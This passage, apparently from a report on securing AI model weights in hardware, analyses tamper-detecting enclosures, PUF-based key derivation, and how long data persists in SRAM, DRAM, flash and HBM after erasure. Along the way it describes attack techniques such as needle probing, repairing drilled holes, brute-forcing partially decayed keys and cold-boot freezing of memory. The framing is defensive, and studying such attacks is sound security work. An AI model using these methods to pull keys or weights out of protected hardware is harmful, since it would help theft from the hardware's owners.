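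Replacements were still going through certification. In June 2026 both versions of the 4770 were on NIST's list of devices under test for FIPS 140-3, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026). In September Private Machines was still resolving comments with its testing laboratory on its next model, the ENFORCER R2, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026). Unless NIST has approved one of them since, these two makers probably have no level 4 device with a current certificate. The hardware protects keys as well as it did before its certificate expired, but the lack of a current certificate is a problem for an AI company that wants to buy certified equipment now.

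### Covering a whole server with radio

A coprocessor card can guard the wrapping key, but the decrypted weights are in a server many times the card's size. Enclosing a whole server in a tamper-detecting mesh is expensive, and the mesh can't be resealed after it is opened for repairs. Staat and colleagues instead tried filling the server's metal case with radio waves to detect tampering.

Radio waves bounce around inside a metal case, and the pattern that reaches a receiving antenna depends on everything in there. If someone pushes a needle in, the pattern changes. The researchers put two antennas in the case and measured how strongly the signal got from one to the other at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz. For each frequency they compared the current strength, a, with a reference strength, b, recorded when the case was known to be intact:

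d = 1 − 2ab ÷ (a² + b²).

If nothing has changed, a equals b and d is 0. If the signal is twice as strong as before, d is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. The value of d depends only on the ratio of a to b, so a change at a faint frequency counts as much as the same relative change at a strong one. The alarm goes off if the average of d over all the frequencies exceeds a threshold.

A robot made the tests repeatable by lowering medical needles, between 0.1 and 2 mm thick, through small holes in the lid. Its positioning resolution was 0.01 mm.

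The researchers first tested an empty aluminium box measuring 60 × 31 × 11 cm, with 416 holes in its lid. They lowered a 0.3 mm needle into 84 of the holes in 4 mm steps. The signal hardly changed for the first 10 mm, and after that the change grew roughly in proportion to depth. Thicker needles had a larger effect. In a test at 21 holes along the line between the antennas, the system reliably detected a 0.1 mm needle, about as thick as a hair, once it was 16 mm deep. Moving the robot without a needle made no noticeable difference, so the system wasn't just detecting the robot.

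The researchers then put a computer mainboard in the box, and after that a mat that absorbs radio waves. Both reduced the effect of a needle, because the waves died out after fewer reflections. Even with the mat, a 0.3 mm needle inserted to a depth of 45 mm stood out from the noise at every hole.

A running server has fans, changing temperatures and electrical interference. The researchers drilled 636 holes in the lid of a Dell rack server, but components blocked most of them, and a needle could pass through only 170. With the fans off, the antennas covered only part of the case well, so the researchers continued with 117 holes in that part.

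For ten days the robot repeatedly inserted a 1 mm needle 40 mm deep, while the server's processors alternated between idling and full load about every three hours. The changes in load clearly affected the radio readings, and sometimes the effect resembled that of a needle. To reduce this effect, the researchers took 300 readings under varying loads before the test began and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most. This step doesn't need any examples of tampering, so a manufacturer could do it for each server.

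The researchers set the alarm threshold just high enough that no normal reading would have set it off. At that setting, the system detected needles at 114 to 116 of the 117 holes, depending on when they looked. A cheaper version, which replaced the laboratory instrument with radio chips that cost less than $5 each, detected needles at 90 to 108 of the holes.

These are good results for a prototype, but the researchers chose the threshold using readings from the same ten days, so the number of false alarms had to be zero. An owner can't use that figure to predict how often the alarm would go off over the next five years, as parts age and dust builds up. The researchers list ageing, shipping and a wider range of temperatures as open problems.

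The blind regions are a bigger worry. The 117 holes leave out about 50 others that a needle could enter, mostly in the part of the server the antennas covered badly. More antennas would help there. But radio waves are also poorly suited to detecting anything within about a quarter of a wavelength of a metal wall (8 to 37 mm at these frequencies). The server's mainboard lies near the bottom of the case, so its underside is probably exposed to drilling from below. The researchers think only a redesign of the server could fix this.

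The prototype was also slow. It averaged ten readings of a quarter of a second each, so a check took two and a half seconds. In that time someone could push a needle in, touch a wire and read a key, since a 32-byte key crosses a circuit board in a tiny fraction of a second. Staat and colleagues expect that more engineering would shorten the readings. They didn't test a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire, which might be much harder to detect than a metal one. Their tests used ready-made holes, though, and drilling through the lid of a live server would probably disturb the signal too.

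They also considered jamming, in which a strong outside signal sets off the alarm, and concluded that an attacker gains nothing by it. That is true of a thief who wants the keys, but a saboteur could use jamming to destroy them.

### A mesh that spins

Götte and Scheuermann avoid expensive meshes in a different way. They spin a coarse, cheap mesh made from ordinary printed circuit boards around the stationary computer. An intruder has to stop the mesh or work on it while it moves.

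An accelerometer on the spinning part detects braking. An object moving in a circle of radius r at angular speed ω has an acceleration of

a = ω² × r.

At 1,000 revolutions per minute, ω is about 105 radians per second, so a sensor 10 cm from the axis measures about 1,100 metres per second squared, or 110 times the pull of gravity. Slowing the mesh to half speed cuts the reading to a quarter, a drop that any commercial accelerometer can detect. The sensor has to be on the mesh because an intruder might cut the shaft and leave the motor turning at its normal speed.

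Götte and Scheuermann also consider the "swivel chair attack", in which the intruder spins along with the mesh while working on it with a soldering iron. At 1,000 revolutions per minute, the surface of the intruder's body would undergo about 100 g of acceleration, and people can tolerate around 20 g for a few seconds. A robot on a turntable would have a better chance. To stay over the same 5 mm patch for ten seconds, it would have to match the speed of the mesh to within about 50 parts per million. It would then have to cut an opening large enough for a stationary probe to reach the computer. Götte and Scheuermann consider this infeasible, but they didn't test that judgement by building such a robot.

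The prototype HSM has room for one or two Raspberry Pis, which are credit-card-sized computers. A hobby drone motor turns the mesh, a lamp shining on solar cells powers the monitor, and an infrared link reports the monitor's readings. The prototype vibrated at high speed, but it exceeded 1,000 revolutions per minute once clamped to a workbench, and the accelerometer's readings closely matched the theory. The weak spot is the shaft, which has to pass through the mesh where the mesh moves slowest. The designers suggest covering it with a second disc that spins independently.

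Spinning has practical advantages. The mesh can have gaps that let cooling air through, so the computer inside can be more powerful than one in a sealed HSM. An authorised technician can stop the device, open it and replace a broken part, which is impossible with a block of resin. False alarms from vibration should also be rare. Even the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan produced ground accelerations of no more than about 3 g, compared with the 110 g that the sensor measures in normal operation.

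The drawback is that the motor uses a lot of power. It needs perhaps 10 watts, so a large laptop battery would run it for about ten hours, and a two-day courier trip would require five to ten such batteries. A conventional monitor can run for years on a built-in battery.

### Known defeats

Staat and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no public case of a successful real-world attack on a state-of-the-art HSM. This is only modestly reassuring, because manufacturers keep their designs secret and governments don't publish their successful attacks.

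Cheaper devices have done worse. In 2008 Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson passed a needle through the enclosures of two card-payment terminals to get past their tamper protection, which let them read card details and PINs. In 2013 Helfmeier and colleagues bypassed the tamper detection on individual chips by probing the silicon from the back.

The best-known break of an IBM coprocessor exploited its software. In 2001 Bond and Clayton, at the University of Cambridge, found a way to extract keys from a 4758 running IBM's banking software. They used commands that the software accepted as legitimate and never touched the mesh, so it had nothing to detect. Anderson, who analysed the same device, found its physical protection good. Götte and Scheuermann cite work from 2019 on how errors in an HSM's software can expose all its secrets, and they say their spinning mesh wouldn't prevent this either. Sealing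 a server likewise wouldn't protect the model weights inside it from flaws in its software.

An attacker may also be able to read secrets from outside without using the software. A newer attack works a little like anti-tamper radio, except that the attacker sends the signal. *Hacking the “unhackable” chips*, an it4sec blog post about a research paper, describes how the attacker sends electromagnetic waves towards a protected device and measures the reflections, for instance through the cable of its power adapter. The blogger suspects that most shielded and tamper-protected systems are vulnerable, but that is a broad claim to base on one paper. Certification only partly covers this kind of attack. According to Encryption Consulting, FIPS 140-3 adds tests for non-invasive attacks at its higher levels, which FIPS 140-2 didn't require. The 4770's level 4 certificate was issued under FIPS 140-2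 and lists "Mitigation of Other Attacks" as not applicable.

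## Enclosures whose structure is the key

A battery-backed mesh protects a stored key by erasing it when someone cuts the mesh. A device can instead compute its key each time it starts, without storing it, by measuring the random manufacturing differences that make its enclosure unique. If someone drills a hole while the device is off, the next measurement gives different values, the device computes the wrong key, and its data stays encrypted. Nothing has to detect the drilling as it happens, so the device doesn't need a battery.

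Engineers call a structure used in this way a physical unclonable function (PUF), because nobody, including the manufacturer, can make a second one with the same random differences. *B-TREPID* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2018) describes an envelope that wraps around a whole circuit board. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) describes covers for the top and bottom of a board, which a factory can make with ordinary technology for flexible circuits. Devices protected this way are also easier to ship than battery-backed ones, which typically travel by priority delivery in insulated boxes with gel packs because heat or vibration on the way can cause a false alarm.

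### From a measurement to a key

The cover is 140 mm square and about a quarter of a millimetre thick. Sixteen copper tracks wind across one layer, and sixteen more cross them on the layer below. The tracks are 0.1 mm wide and 0.1 mm apart. Each upper track crosses each lower track about 1,800 times, and together these crossings form a capacitor of about 50 picofarads. Etching never leaves the copper perfectly even, so two neighbouring capacitors typically differ by about 30 femtofarads, less than a thousandth of their capacitance.

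To measure such a small difference, the circuit sends opposite signals into two neighbouring upper tracks and measures the current in a lower one. The two capacitors' shared capacitance cancels out, leaving only the difference. Eight pairs of upper tracks and sixteen lower tracks give 128 differences, and the device expresses each as a number between −10,000 and +10,000.

Next, the device quantizes the numbers. It divides the range into 40 intervals, each 500 wide, and records only which interval each number falls in. A value near the edge of its interval could easily fall into the next one when read again, so at the factory the device stores each value's offset from the middle of its interval and subtracts that offset from every later reading.

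Some values still end up in the wrong interval. Immler and colleagues report an error rate of at most 0.1% per value at room temperature. At that rate, about 12% of start-ups would have at least one wrong value among the 128, which is enough to make the key useless.

The device therefore needs error correction, and *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* sets out a suitable scheme called fuzzy commitment. At the factory, the device picks a random secret and adds redundancy to it, so that a decoder can recover the secret even if a few symbols are wrong. Call the result C, and call the 128 interval numbers X. The device encrypts its other keys under the secret, deletes the secret, and stores

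helper data = C ⊕ X.

At start-up it measures the enclosure again, gets X′, and computes

helper data ⊕ X′ = C ⊕ (X ⊕ X′).

X and X′ cancel wherever they agree, which leaves C with errors only where the measurement has changed. The decoder removes these errors if there aren't too many, and the recovered secret then serves as a wrapping key. The helper data can stay in ordinary flash memory, because it is of little use to someone who can't measure the intact enclosure.

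### How much error to correct

Suppose one difference measures 1,460 at the factory. It falls in the interval from 1,000 to 1,500, whose middle is 1,250, so the device stores an offset of 210.

| Situation | Reading | After subtracting 210 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the factory | 1,460 | 1,250 | 1,000–1,500 |
| Hot day (+90) | 1,550 | 1,340 | 1,000–1,500 |
| Aged cover (−30) | 1,430 | 1,220 | 1,000–1,500 |
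| Drilled hole (−700) | 760 | 550 | 500–1,000 |

The offset lets the device tolerate heat and ageing, so only the hole changes the result. Without it, the hot day alone would have put the value in the wrong interval.

The numbers in this example are invented, but they are in line with the covers paper. After averaging ten readings, the noise had a standard deviation of 39 points, and the researchers allowed for up to 130 points of temperature drift. To keep 99.9% of readings in the right interval, the width has to be about

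2 × (3.29 × 39 + 130) ≈ 517 points.

A 0.3 mm hole cuts at least one upper and one lower track. The upper track contributes to 16 of the differences and the lower track to 8, with one in common, so the hole affects at least 16 + 8 − 1 = 23 differences. In the tests, the affected differences shifted by 500 points or more.

The decoder has to correct errors caused by heat without correcting those caused by a hole. Immler and colleagues typically saw fewer than three to five wrong values from temperature effects. A decoder that can fix six would therefore work on a hot day but fail after a hole that spoils 23 values. Raising the limit to ten to suit a harsher climate would also let it correct the damage from a carefully repaired hole, which in one test changed only eight values. An attacker can gain a little more by working at the temperature at which the factory recorded the values, because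 then heat doesn't use up any of the corrections.

### Drilling a hole and repairing it

The researchers measured 115 covers and estimated that one contains about 665 bits of entropy, or unpredictability, under ideal conditions. With intervals wide enough to allow for temperature, the estimate falls to about 535 bits. The B-TREPID envelope, which measures 18.5 by 9 cm, has an estimated maximum of 560 bits.

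A 256-bit key may have less margin than these figures suggest, because an attacker who reaches the measuring circuit through a hole might be able to read all the surviving values and have to guess only the ones the hole destroyed. The researchers estimated how hard this guessing is with min-entropy, which is based on the chance that an attacker's single best guess is right. It comes to 3.46 bits per value.

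| Attack | Values changed (of 128) | Left to guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm hole near the start of a track | 127 | 439 bits |
| 0.3 mm hole in the middle of a track | 47 | 163 bits |
| 5 mm hole, four cut tracks rewired | 18 | 62 bits |
| 0.3 mm hole, cut tracks repaired | 8 | 28 bits |

The unrepaired holes leave far too many bits for an attacker to guess. The last row is more worrying, because 28 bits means about 270 million possibilities, which an ordinary computer can search quickly. The researchers acknowledge that this is feasible, although they don't know how anyone could read the measurements through such a small repaired hole. They also made the 5 mm attack easier than it would be in practice by opening the target chip's package beforehand, leaving out the heatsink, and rewiring the lower tracks from the inside before mounting the cover.

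All these attacks also caused a large change in the total capacitances, which the device checks separately, and a simpler test for cut tracks would have detected the unrepaired holes. But a chip has to run these checks, and an attacker who could disable them would only have to recover the missing part of the key. Immler and colleagues consider it challenging to disable the checks without destroying more of the cover. To make repairs harder, they suggest mixing random particles into the insulating material, so that rejoining a track wouldn't restore its original capacitance.

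The mesh is certain to detect a hole only if the hole is wide enough. A 0.2 mm drill must cut at least one track, but a 0.1 mm drill might pass between tracks. The researchers argue that such narrow holes are of little use to an attacker. A fine drill can usually reach only about 15 times its diameter, so a 0.3 mm drill reaches 4.5 mm, while the board lies 7.4 mm below the cover's surface. The probing needles they considered also had shafts 0.5 mm thick, too thick to fit through such a hole.

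Lasers avoid the limit on drill length. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* accepts that they can make holes a few hundredths of a millimetre wide, and relies on a thick casing, resin and the width of the needles to keep an attacker from using the holes. It also cites a 2021 study by Garb and others that examined very small drill holes, magnetic probing and bypassed tracks, and proposed countermeasures.

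An attacker could also try to learn the key without damaging the cover. Immler and colleagues X-rayed one and could see the mesh through its copper shield, but they found nothing in the images that revealed the capacitances. Touching the tracks with a probe adds more than 20 femtofarads, which is nearly as large as the differences the attacker wants to measure. In what the researchers call a "Frankenstein" attack, the attacker patches a hole with a piece of another cover. They couldn't test this because their laser couldn't cut the material, but they expect differences between production batches to make a patch noticeable.

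### Heat may change more than a drill does

The tests in the covers paper ran between −20 and +60 °C on one circuit board with three covers. The 130-point limit on drift comes from a representative group of values for one pair of tracks. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* reports much larger changes in temperature data from the same project, even after correcting for shifts common to a whole group. At 60 °C most values had moved by up to 700 points, and the largest change was 1,500.

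This is a serious problem for the scheme, because heat can then move a value further than a hole does. Wider intervals tolerate more drift but can also hide a hole. By the formula above, allowing for 400 points of drift would require intervals about 1,060 points wide, and a hole that shifted a value by 500 would leave it in the same interval. The error-correcting code proposed in the later paper works from 5 to 35 °C, similar to the operating range of existing HSMs but much narrower than the range in the original tests.

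The evidence on ageing is more encouraging. The researchers repeatedly dried the covers at 110 °C and then exposed them to 90 °C at 85% humidity. Most values returned to within 30 points of where they started. The exceptions were in the folded flaps, which the researchers hadn't fixed in place with resin as they would in a finished product. The researchers didn't age the measuring circuit, so the tests are weak evidence of how a complete device would hold up over ten years.

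### Are 128 measurements enough?

Ordinary error correction doesn't distinguish between heat and drilling. The later paper adapts a code from communications theory, designed for sending a message to a receiver without informing an eavesdropper who has a worse connection. The owner and the attacker both have to measure the enclosure despite noise and heat, but the attacker also has to cope with the damage from the hole. The code relies on symbols that the owner can recover reliably but the attacker can't, and puts random filler in the symbols that both could read.

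In simulations based on the measured covers, this produced a 306-bit secret and left an attacker with about 100 bits to guess. At 20 °C, the better of two decoders failed about once in a million attempts. A company that restarted 10,000 such devices daily would see a failure about every 100 days. In the scheme as described, a failed decryption triggers erasure, so a designer would probably want the device to measure again before erasing anything.

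Maringer and Hiller (2025) are less optimistic. In *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, they calculate that in one practical scenario an enclosure needs at least 459 measured values for 128-bit security, while the prototypes have 128 values. It needs so many because correcting noise uses up part of the entropy, and the design has to assume that an attacker learns another part. They also prove that earlier helper-data schemes can't reach the required security without leaking information about the secret. They find that 1,400 values would be enough even if an attack destroyed only 18% or 36% of them, depending on how precisely the attacker can measure the rest.

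Doubling the tracks in each direction would give 16 × 32 = 512 differences. But with the same track width and area, each capacitor would have a quarter as many crossings. By the covers paper's statistical model, that would halve the random variation, while the circuit's noise might not fall with it. Finer tracks would allow more crossings, and some manufacturers can make them 0.025 mm wide, but tracks that fine are more likely to be manufactured with breaks or short circuits.

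Other materials could supply the key. A talk at the 35th Chaos Communication Congress proposed deriving it from how radio waves travel inside a computer's case, with no circuit to detect an attack or delete data. *Glitter PUF* (Moeskops, Aljuffri and colleagues, 2025) uses images of light reflected from glitter.

### Once the device is running

After start-up, the device's working memory holds the key and any decrypted data. Damaging the enclosure doesn't change that copy of the key, so the device has to detect an intrusion and erase the key, just as a battery-backed module does. The tracks that supplied the key now act as sensors. The device alternates between testing for cut or short-circuited tracks and measuring the capacitances. It raises the alarm if a capacitance difference moves too far from its start-up value or changes too much between measurements, or if a total capacitance is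 more than about 15% away from the average.

The measuring circuit also sends the rest of the system a continuous "heartbeat" signal, which stops when an alarm is triggered. Destroying the circuit in one blow would also stop the signal.

One weakness of this design is that measurement is slow. One pass over all 128 differences takes about 38 milliseconds, and the ten passes used to derive the key take 384. Rechecking the key would therefore be too slow to stop an attacker who needs only a few milliseconds, so the device uses the separate, faster test for cut tracks. *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* acknowledges that battery-backed enclosures have the advantage of responding instantly. A dedicated measuring chip about 5 mm square can read 16 differences at once, but less accurately.

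The attacker may also cut the power during the break-in. Immler and colleagues note that the device needs enough stored energy to finish the erasure, and separate protection against data remaining in memory.

An undamaged enclosure produces the right key for whoever switches it on, including a thief who has taken the whole device. The software inside therefore has to require a password or some other authorisation before it releases anything.

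In 2021, Garb, Obermaier and Ferres combined the envelope, the measuring chip and key-management software into a complete HSM design called FORTRESS. The design covers the device's whole life, including shipment. It also allows re-enrolment, in which the device measures its enclosure again and creates new helper data. This is useful after a rough journey or years of ageing, but it can't rescue data once the enclosure has changed too much, because the device must first recover the old secret.

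In that case, a crack from a fall has the same effect as an attack. Replacing the cover doesn't help, because the new one has different capacitances. The designers didn't intend even the owner to open the device for repairs. The data is permanently lost unless the owner has wrapped the data key under a second key somewhere else.

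## What survives an erase command

Detection and erasure together must take less time than the attacker needs to read the data or stop the erasure. A device can erase memory by overwriting it or by cutting its power. Overwriting needs electricity and a working controller until the last byte is overwritten, so an attacker can stop it by removing either one. Cutting the power avoids that problem, but the data fades gradually, and cold slows the fading. The data that remains is called remanence, and how long it lasts depends mainly on the type of memory.

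### Keys in static RAM

Security devices usually hold their keys in static RAM (SRAM), the fast memory that also forms the caches inside processors. Each cell is a loop of transistors that holds a 0 or a 1 for as long as it has power. Without power, the charge in the loop leaks away. Hoque, Halseide and colleagues, in *Data Remanence Vulnerabilities in Commercial SRAM at Low Temperature*, estimate the retention time as

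retention time ≈ capacitance × voltage drop ÷ leakage current.

The leakage current falls steeply as the chip gets colder, so the same charge lasts much longer.

Engineers found in the 1980s that SRAM could keep data without power for seconds or minutes below about −20 °C, so some designers made their devices erase everything at that temperature. Skorobogatov (2002), in *Low temperature data remanence in static RAM*, tested whether this temperature threshold still held. The test circuit filled each of eight chips, made between 1987 and 2000, with all zeros or all ones. It then cut the power, waited, restored the power and counted the bits that had kept their value.

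At room temperature, the chips retained data for 37 milliseconds to 13 seconds with the supply pin unconnected. Grounding the pin drained the charge faster and cut the range to 12 milliseconds to 3.5 seconds. Several chips held data for dangerously long periods above −20 °C, while others kept 80% of it for a minute only at −50 °C or colder. Skorobogatov's poster *Hardware Security* gives retention times of up to 10 hours.

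The chips that used the least standby power generally kept their data longest, because they leaked the least current. A designer who wants the key memory to run for years on a small battery will therefore usually have to accept longer retention. Retention also varied between versions of the same chip from one manufacturer, so Skorobogatov recommends testing samples before use and measuring the standby current of each chip in a batch.

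Erasure doesn't have to destroy every bit of a key, but it has to destroy enough of them. Suppose an attacker recovers a 128-bit key with 13 wrong bits and doesn't know which ones they are. There are

128! ÷ (115! × 13!) ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁷

possibilities, which 10,000 computers testing a billion keys a second each could search in six hours. With 25 wrong bits, the same computers would need about 800,000 years. Skorobogatov therefore wants at least 20% of the cells corrupted. A 256-bit key is safer against this search, since even 10% of wrong bits leaves about 2¹¹⁸ possibilities.

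More recently, Hoque and colleagues stored a small black-and-white picture in a microcontroller's SRAM and cut the power. At room temperature the picture began to degrade after 14 milliseconds and was gone after 45. At −25 °C it was almost undamaged after 600 milliseconds. They also compared three separate memory chips, and those with smaller transistors lost data sooner. That trend favours the defender, but even 14 milliseconds is long compared with the IBM coprocessor's overwrite, which takes less than one. Active overwriting may also be why IBM can set its cold trigger as low as −38 °C, a temperature at which some of Skorobogatov's chips would have kept their contents for a long time without power.

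An attacker may not need to cool the memory to preserve its contents. Different parts of a modern chip often have separate power supplies, and *SRAM Has No Chill*, by Mahmod and Hicks, describes an attack that uses this to keep the SRAM powered while the rest of the chip restarts. The contents never start to fade. A device that erases its keys only by switching itself off would be vulnerable to this attack.

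SRAM can also keep a trace of a value that it held for a long time. A transistor that stays on for months becomes harder to switch on. When an SRAM cell powers up, small differences between its transistors determine whether it starts as a 0 or a 1, so an aged cell tends to start with the opposite of the value it used to hold. Overwriting the cell doesn't reverse the ageing, so a thief might recover part of an old key by powering up the chip many times. *Data Remanence in Semiconductor Devices* (Gutmann, 2001) covers the physics of remanence in such chips.

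The usual countermeasure is to invert every bit of the key at regular intervals, so that each cell spends about half its time at 0 and half at 1. The device needs one extra bit to record whether the key is inverted. It can also move the key around in memory. These measures matter most for a wrapping key that stays in the same device for years.

### Freezing main memory

A computer's main memory is dynamic RAM (DRAM), which stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks even while the computer is on, so the memory controller has to refresh every cell many times a second. Most cells could hold their data much longer without a refresh, which makes "cold-boot" attacks possible.

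For their 2008 paper *Lest We Remember*, Halderman, Schoen and colleagues tested six computers made between 1999 and 2007. They filled parts of the memory with a random-looking pattern, cut the power for a set time and counted the errors. Completely decayed memory has about 50% errors, because half the bits match by chance. At normal operating temperatures, the memory took from 2.5 seconds to more than a minute to decay completely.

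They then cooled the memory of four of the machines to about −50 °C while the machines were running. An ordinary can of dust-removal spray, held upside down, can do this.

| Machine | Time without power | Errors, no cooling | Errors at −50 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1999) | 5 minutes | 50% | 0.000095% |
| B (2001) | 10 minutes | 50% | 0.000036% |
| C (2003) | 6 minutes | 42% | 0.00144% |
| D (2006) | 80 seconds | 50% | 0.18% |

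After an hour in liquid nitrogen, memory from machine A had only about 14,000 wrong bits in a megabyte, well under 1%.

In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker restarts the computer from a small program that copies whatever is still in memory. Cutting the power briefly before restarting keeps the operating system from wiping its keys. If the computer clears its memory at start-up, the attacker can move the cooled memory modules to another machine that doesn't.

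Halderman and colleagues could also repair damaged keys. Encryption software usually expands its key into a series of values, called a key schedule, and keeps the whole series in memory to save time. The extra values work like a backup copy of the key. Each memory cell also decays almost entirely in one direction, which narrows down the possible errors. For 128-bit keys of the widely used AES cipher, their program took a fraction of a second to rebuild a key with 7% of its bits decayed, and within 30 seconds it could rebuild about half of the keys with 15% decayed. They extended the method to 256-bit keys. Skorobogatov's 20% rule assumes that the attacker has only the key itself, so a device has to erase the key schedule as well.

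Newer memory mostly loses its data faster once the power is cut. The firmware company 3mdeb tested twelve modules of the two most recent types, DDR4 and DDR5, at about 18 °C (*Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2*, 2025). Eleven lost practically everything within seven seconds, and the three desktop DDR5 modules appeared to lose it immediately. The exception was a 4 GB DDR4 module from Kingston. Only 6% of its bits had changed after 20 seconds without power, and it took two minutes to decay completely. A larger module from the same product family lost its data almost at once.

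The engineers ran each series only once and didn't cool the modules, so the results don't rule out a cold-boot attack on DDR5. Scrambling may also explain the instant losses. Many memory controllers scramble data before storing it, and if the scrambling changes at each start, perfectly preserved data looks 50% wrong. Unless the testers switched scrambling off, the chips may have kept more data than the tests showed. 3mdeb's *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) advises owners to wait two minutes after shutdown before leaving a computer unattended.

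Scrambling isn't a reliable defence. *CODIC* (2021), a proposal for adding new functions to DRAM, notes that researchers have already broken scrambling in cold-boot attacks. Full memory encryption is much stronger because the processor encrypts everything it sends to memory and keeps the key on its own chip, so frozen modules contain only ciphertext. *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) lists memory encryption among the proposed defences, along with keeping encryption keys only in processor registers.

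With memory encryption, the processor can erase its key instead of overwriting the whole memory. An attacker then has to get the key out of the processor before it is erased, which is much harder than unplugging a memory module.

### Spare blocks in flash

Flash memory keeps its data for years without power, so switching off a solid-state drive erases nothing. Overwriting is also unreliable, because a drive writes data in pages of a few kilobytes but can only erase whole blocks of many pages. When the computer changes a page, the drive writes the new version somewhere else and marks the old one as out of date. The old version stays on the chip until the drive erases its block, which may be much later. The computer can't address these leftover pages, but someone who removes the chips can read them directly.

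In *Reliably Erasing Data from Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), Wei, Grupp and colleagues wrote recognisable patterns to drives, erased them by various methods, and then read the flash chips with their own hardware. The drives' built-in erase commands worked when the manufacturer had implemented them properly, but one drive reported success with all its data still intact. Overwriting the entire visible capacity twice was usually but not always enough.

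Overwriting individual files never erased them completely. On drives with the standard SATA connection, between 4% and 75% of a file's contents survived. For an AI company, the equivalent would be overwriting a model's weights file on a drive that also holds other data.

The drives in that study are now about fifteen years old, so its failure rates are weak evidence about current products. But drives still write new versions of data to a different location and have spare capacity, so cryptographic erasure remains the safer choice.

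### The weights in an accelerator

An accelerator keeps its share of the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM chips in the same package as the processor. With 192 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, overwriting all of it takes at least

192 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ (8 × 10¹² bytes per second) = 0.024 seconds.

All eleven accelerators that hold the 2 TB model can overwrite their memory at the same time, so the whole model could be gone in 24 milliseconds. In practice it would take longer, because each accelerator first has to interrupt its current work, and writes rarely reach the theoretical speed.

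Copying the memory from outside takes much longer than erasing it. Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Part II* of their report on hardware controls for AI that Nvidia lets other devices in a server access HBM directly, although the chips' confidential computing mode currently blocks this. Over a connection that carries 64 GB per second, copying 192 GB would take three seconds. That leaves plenty of time for a 24-millisecond erasure if the breach is detected quickly. But an anti-tamper radio that needs two and a half seconds per check could let an intruder with a working connection copy 160 GB before the alarm.

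If the power fails before the erasure finishes, the outcome depends on how long HBM retains data without power. There seem to be no published measurements of this, but *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on AI systems, lists memory retention across restarts as a threat to model parameters.

The closest evidence comes from tests of HBM2, an older generation, in which the chips stayed powered but were refreshed less often or not at all. Manufacturers guarantee that HBM2 keeps its data without errors for 32 milliseconds between refreshes, according to *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (2023). That guarantee is very conservative, since only the weakest cells failed when Kwon, Wen and colleagues stretched the interval to about two seconds with the base of the stack at 70 °C (*Temperature Estimation of HBM2 Channels with Tail Distribution of Retention Errors*, 2022).

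In *ColumnDisturb*, Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues (2025) studied a kind of interference in which keeping one row of memory cells active damages data in thousands of others. They left four HBM2 chips without refresh for one, two and four seconds. The interference caused only 1.6 to 2.4 times as many errors as leaving the chips idle, so a defender couldn't use it to wipe the memory quickly.

The same researchers' figures for ordinary DDR4 memory better show how slowly idle cells decay. In one Samsung module, 16 seconds without refresh produced about 416 wrong bits per row. A row in this kind of module normally has 65,536 bits, so more than 99% of the data survived. The researchers ran their tests at 85 °C unless they stated otherwise, yet most of 3mdeb's DDR4 modules lost everything within seconds at room temperature, which is much cooler. The modules were different, but that probably doesn't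 explain such a large gap. Perhaps the collapse of the supply voltage drains the cells faster than a missed refresh does, which would help anyone protecting HBM. Or perhaps scrambling and start-up routines hid data that was still there, in which case an attacker with better equipment could recover more than 3mdeb did.

An attacker can't simply unplug HBM and move it to another machine, as they could with ordinary memory. They would probably have to restart the accelerator and read the memory through its controller. Kwon and colleagues mention that a test port built into HBM isn't accessible after assembly. Start-up may also destroy the data. 3mdeb couldn't get useful results from server memory with error correction, because the firmware overwrites all of it at start-up to avoid false errors. If an accelerator does the same before it accepts any commands, a thief would have to bypass that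 step.

Temperature could help either the defender or the attacker. *Retention Time Measurements and Modelling of Bit Error Rates* (Weis, Jung and colleagues, 2015) notes that retention time falls exponentially with temperature and that stacked memory is particularly hard to cool. A hot accelerator should therefore lose its data sooner. But many accelerators are liquid-cooled, and an attacker who controls the coolant could chill the memory before cutting the power. Until someone measures HBM directly, a cautious designer should assume that it holds readable weights for at least several seconds after a power cut, and for much longer when cold.

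### Finishing before the attacker

The defender needs enough stored energy inside the enclosure to complete the erasure after the power fails. For an accelerator that draws 1,000 watts, 24 milliseconds of overwriting takes

1,000 watts × 0.024 seconds = 24 joules.

A bank of capacitors totalling about 0.07 farads could supply this energy while its voltage dropped from 48 to 40 volts. A designer would want several times as much capacitance, to allow for slower writes and ageing capacitors. That still seems manageable, although the circuit has to deliver the energy at very high power and sit close to the accelerator, where an intruder can't cut the connection. O'Gara and colleagues suggest research into memory that wipes itself when tampered with, for use in AI hardware. They caution that much existing work on hardware security concerns smart cards and microcontrollers, which use little power.

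The device should erase the wrapping key, the data keys and their key schedules before the weights, because erasing them takes almost no time and an attacker could use them to decrypt every encrypted copy of the model. If the attacker then stops the device halfway through overwriting the weights, they have at most half the contents of each accelerator's memory. If the device started with the weights and lost power before erasing the keys, the attacker could decrypt the full 2 TB from a stolen drive.

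An accelerator that encrypted its HBM could avoid the 24-millisecond overwrite by keeping the memory key in SRAM on the processor chip and erasing only that key, as a server with encrypted main memory can. The difficulty is encrypting and decrypting 8 terabytes per second without slowing the model down.

The safest way to erase the SRAM that holds the keys is to overwrite it, cut its power and then connect its supply line to ground. Overwriting defeats an attacker who keeps the SRAM powered from outside, and grounding speeds up the decay of the stored data if the overwriting fails.

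A low-temperature trigger should go off before cooling has extended the retention time by much. HSMs need low limits because they may be shipped through freezing weather with their keys inside. An accelerator in a data centre runs hot and can be shipped without weights in its memory, so its owner could set the limit well above freezing whenever a model is loaded. The sensors would have to be on the memory itself, since an attacker may use a can of spray to cool only one part of the board.

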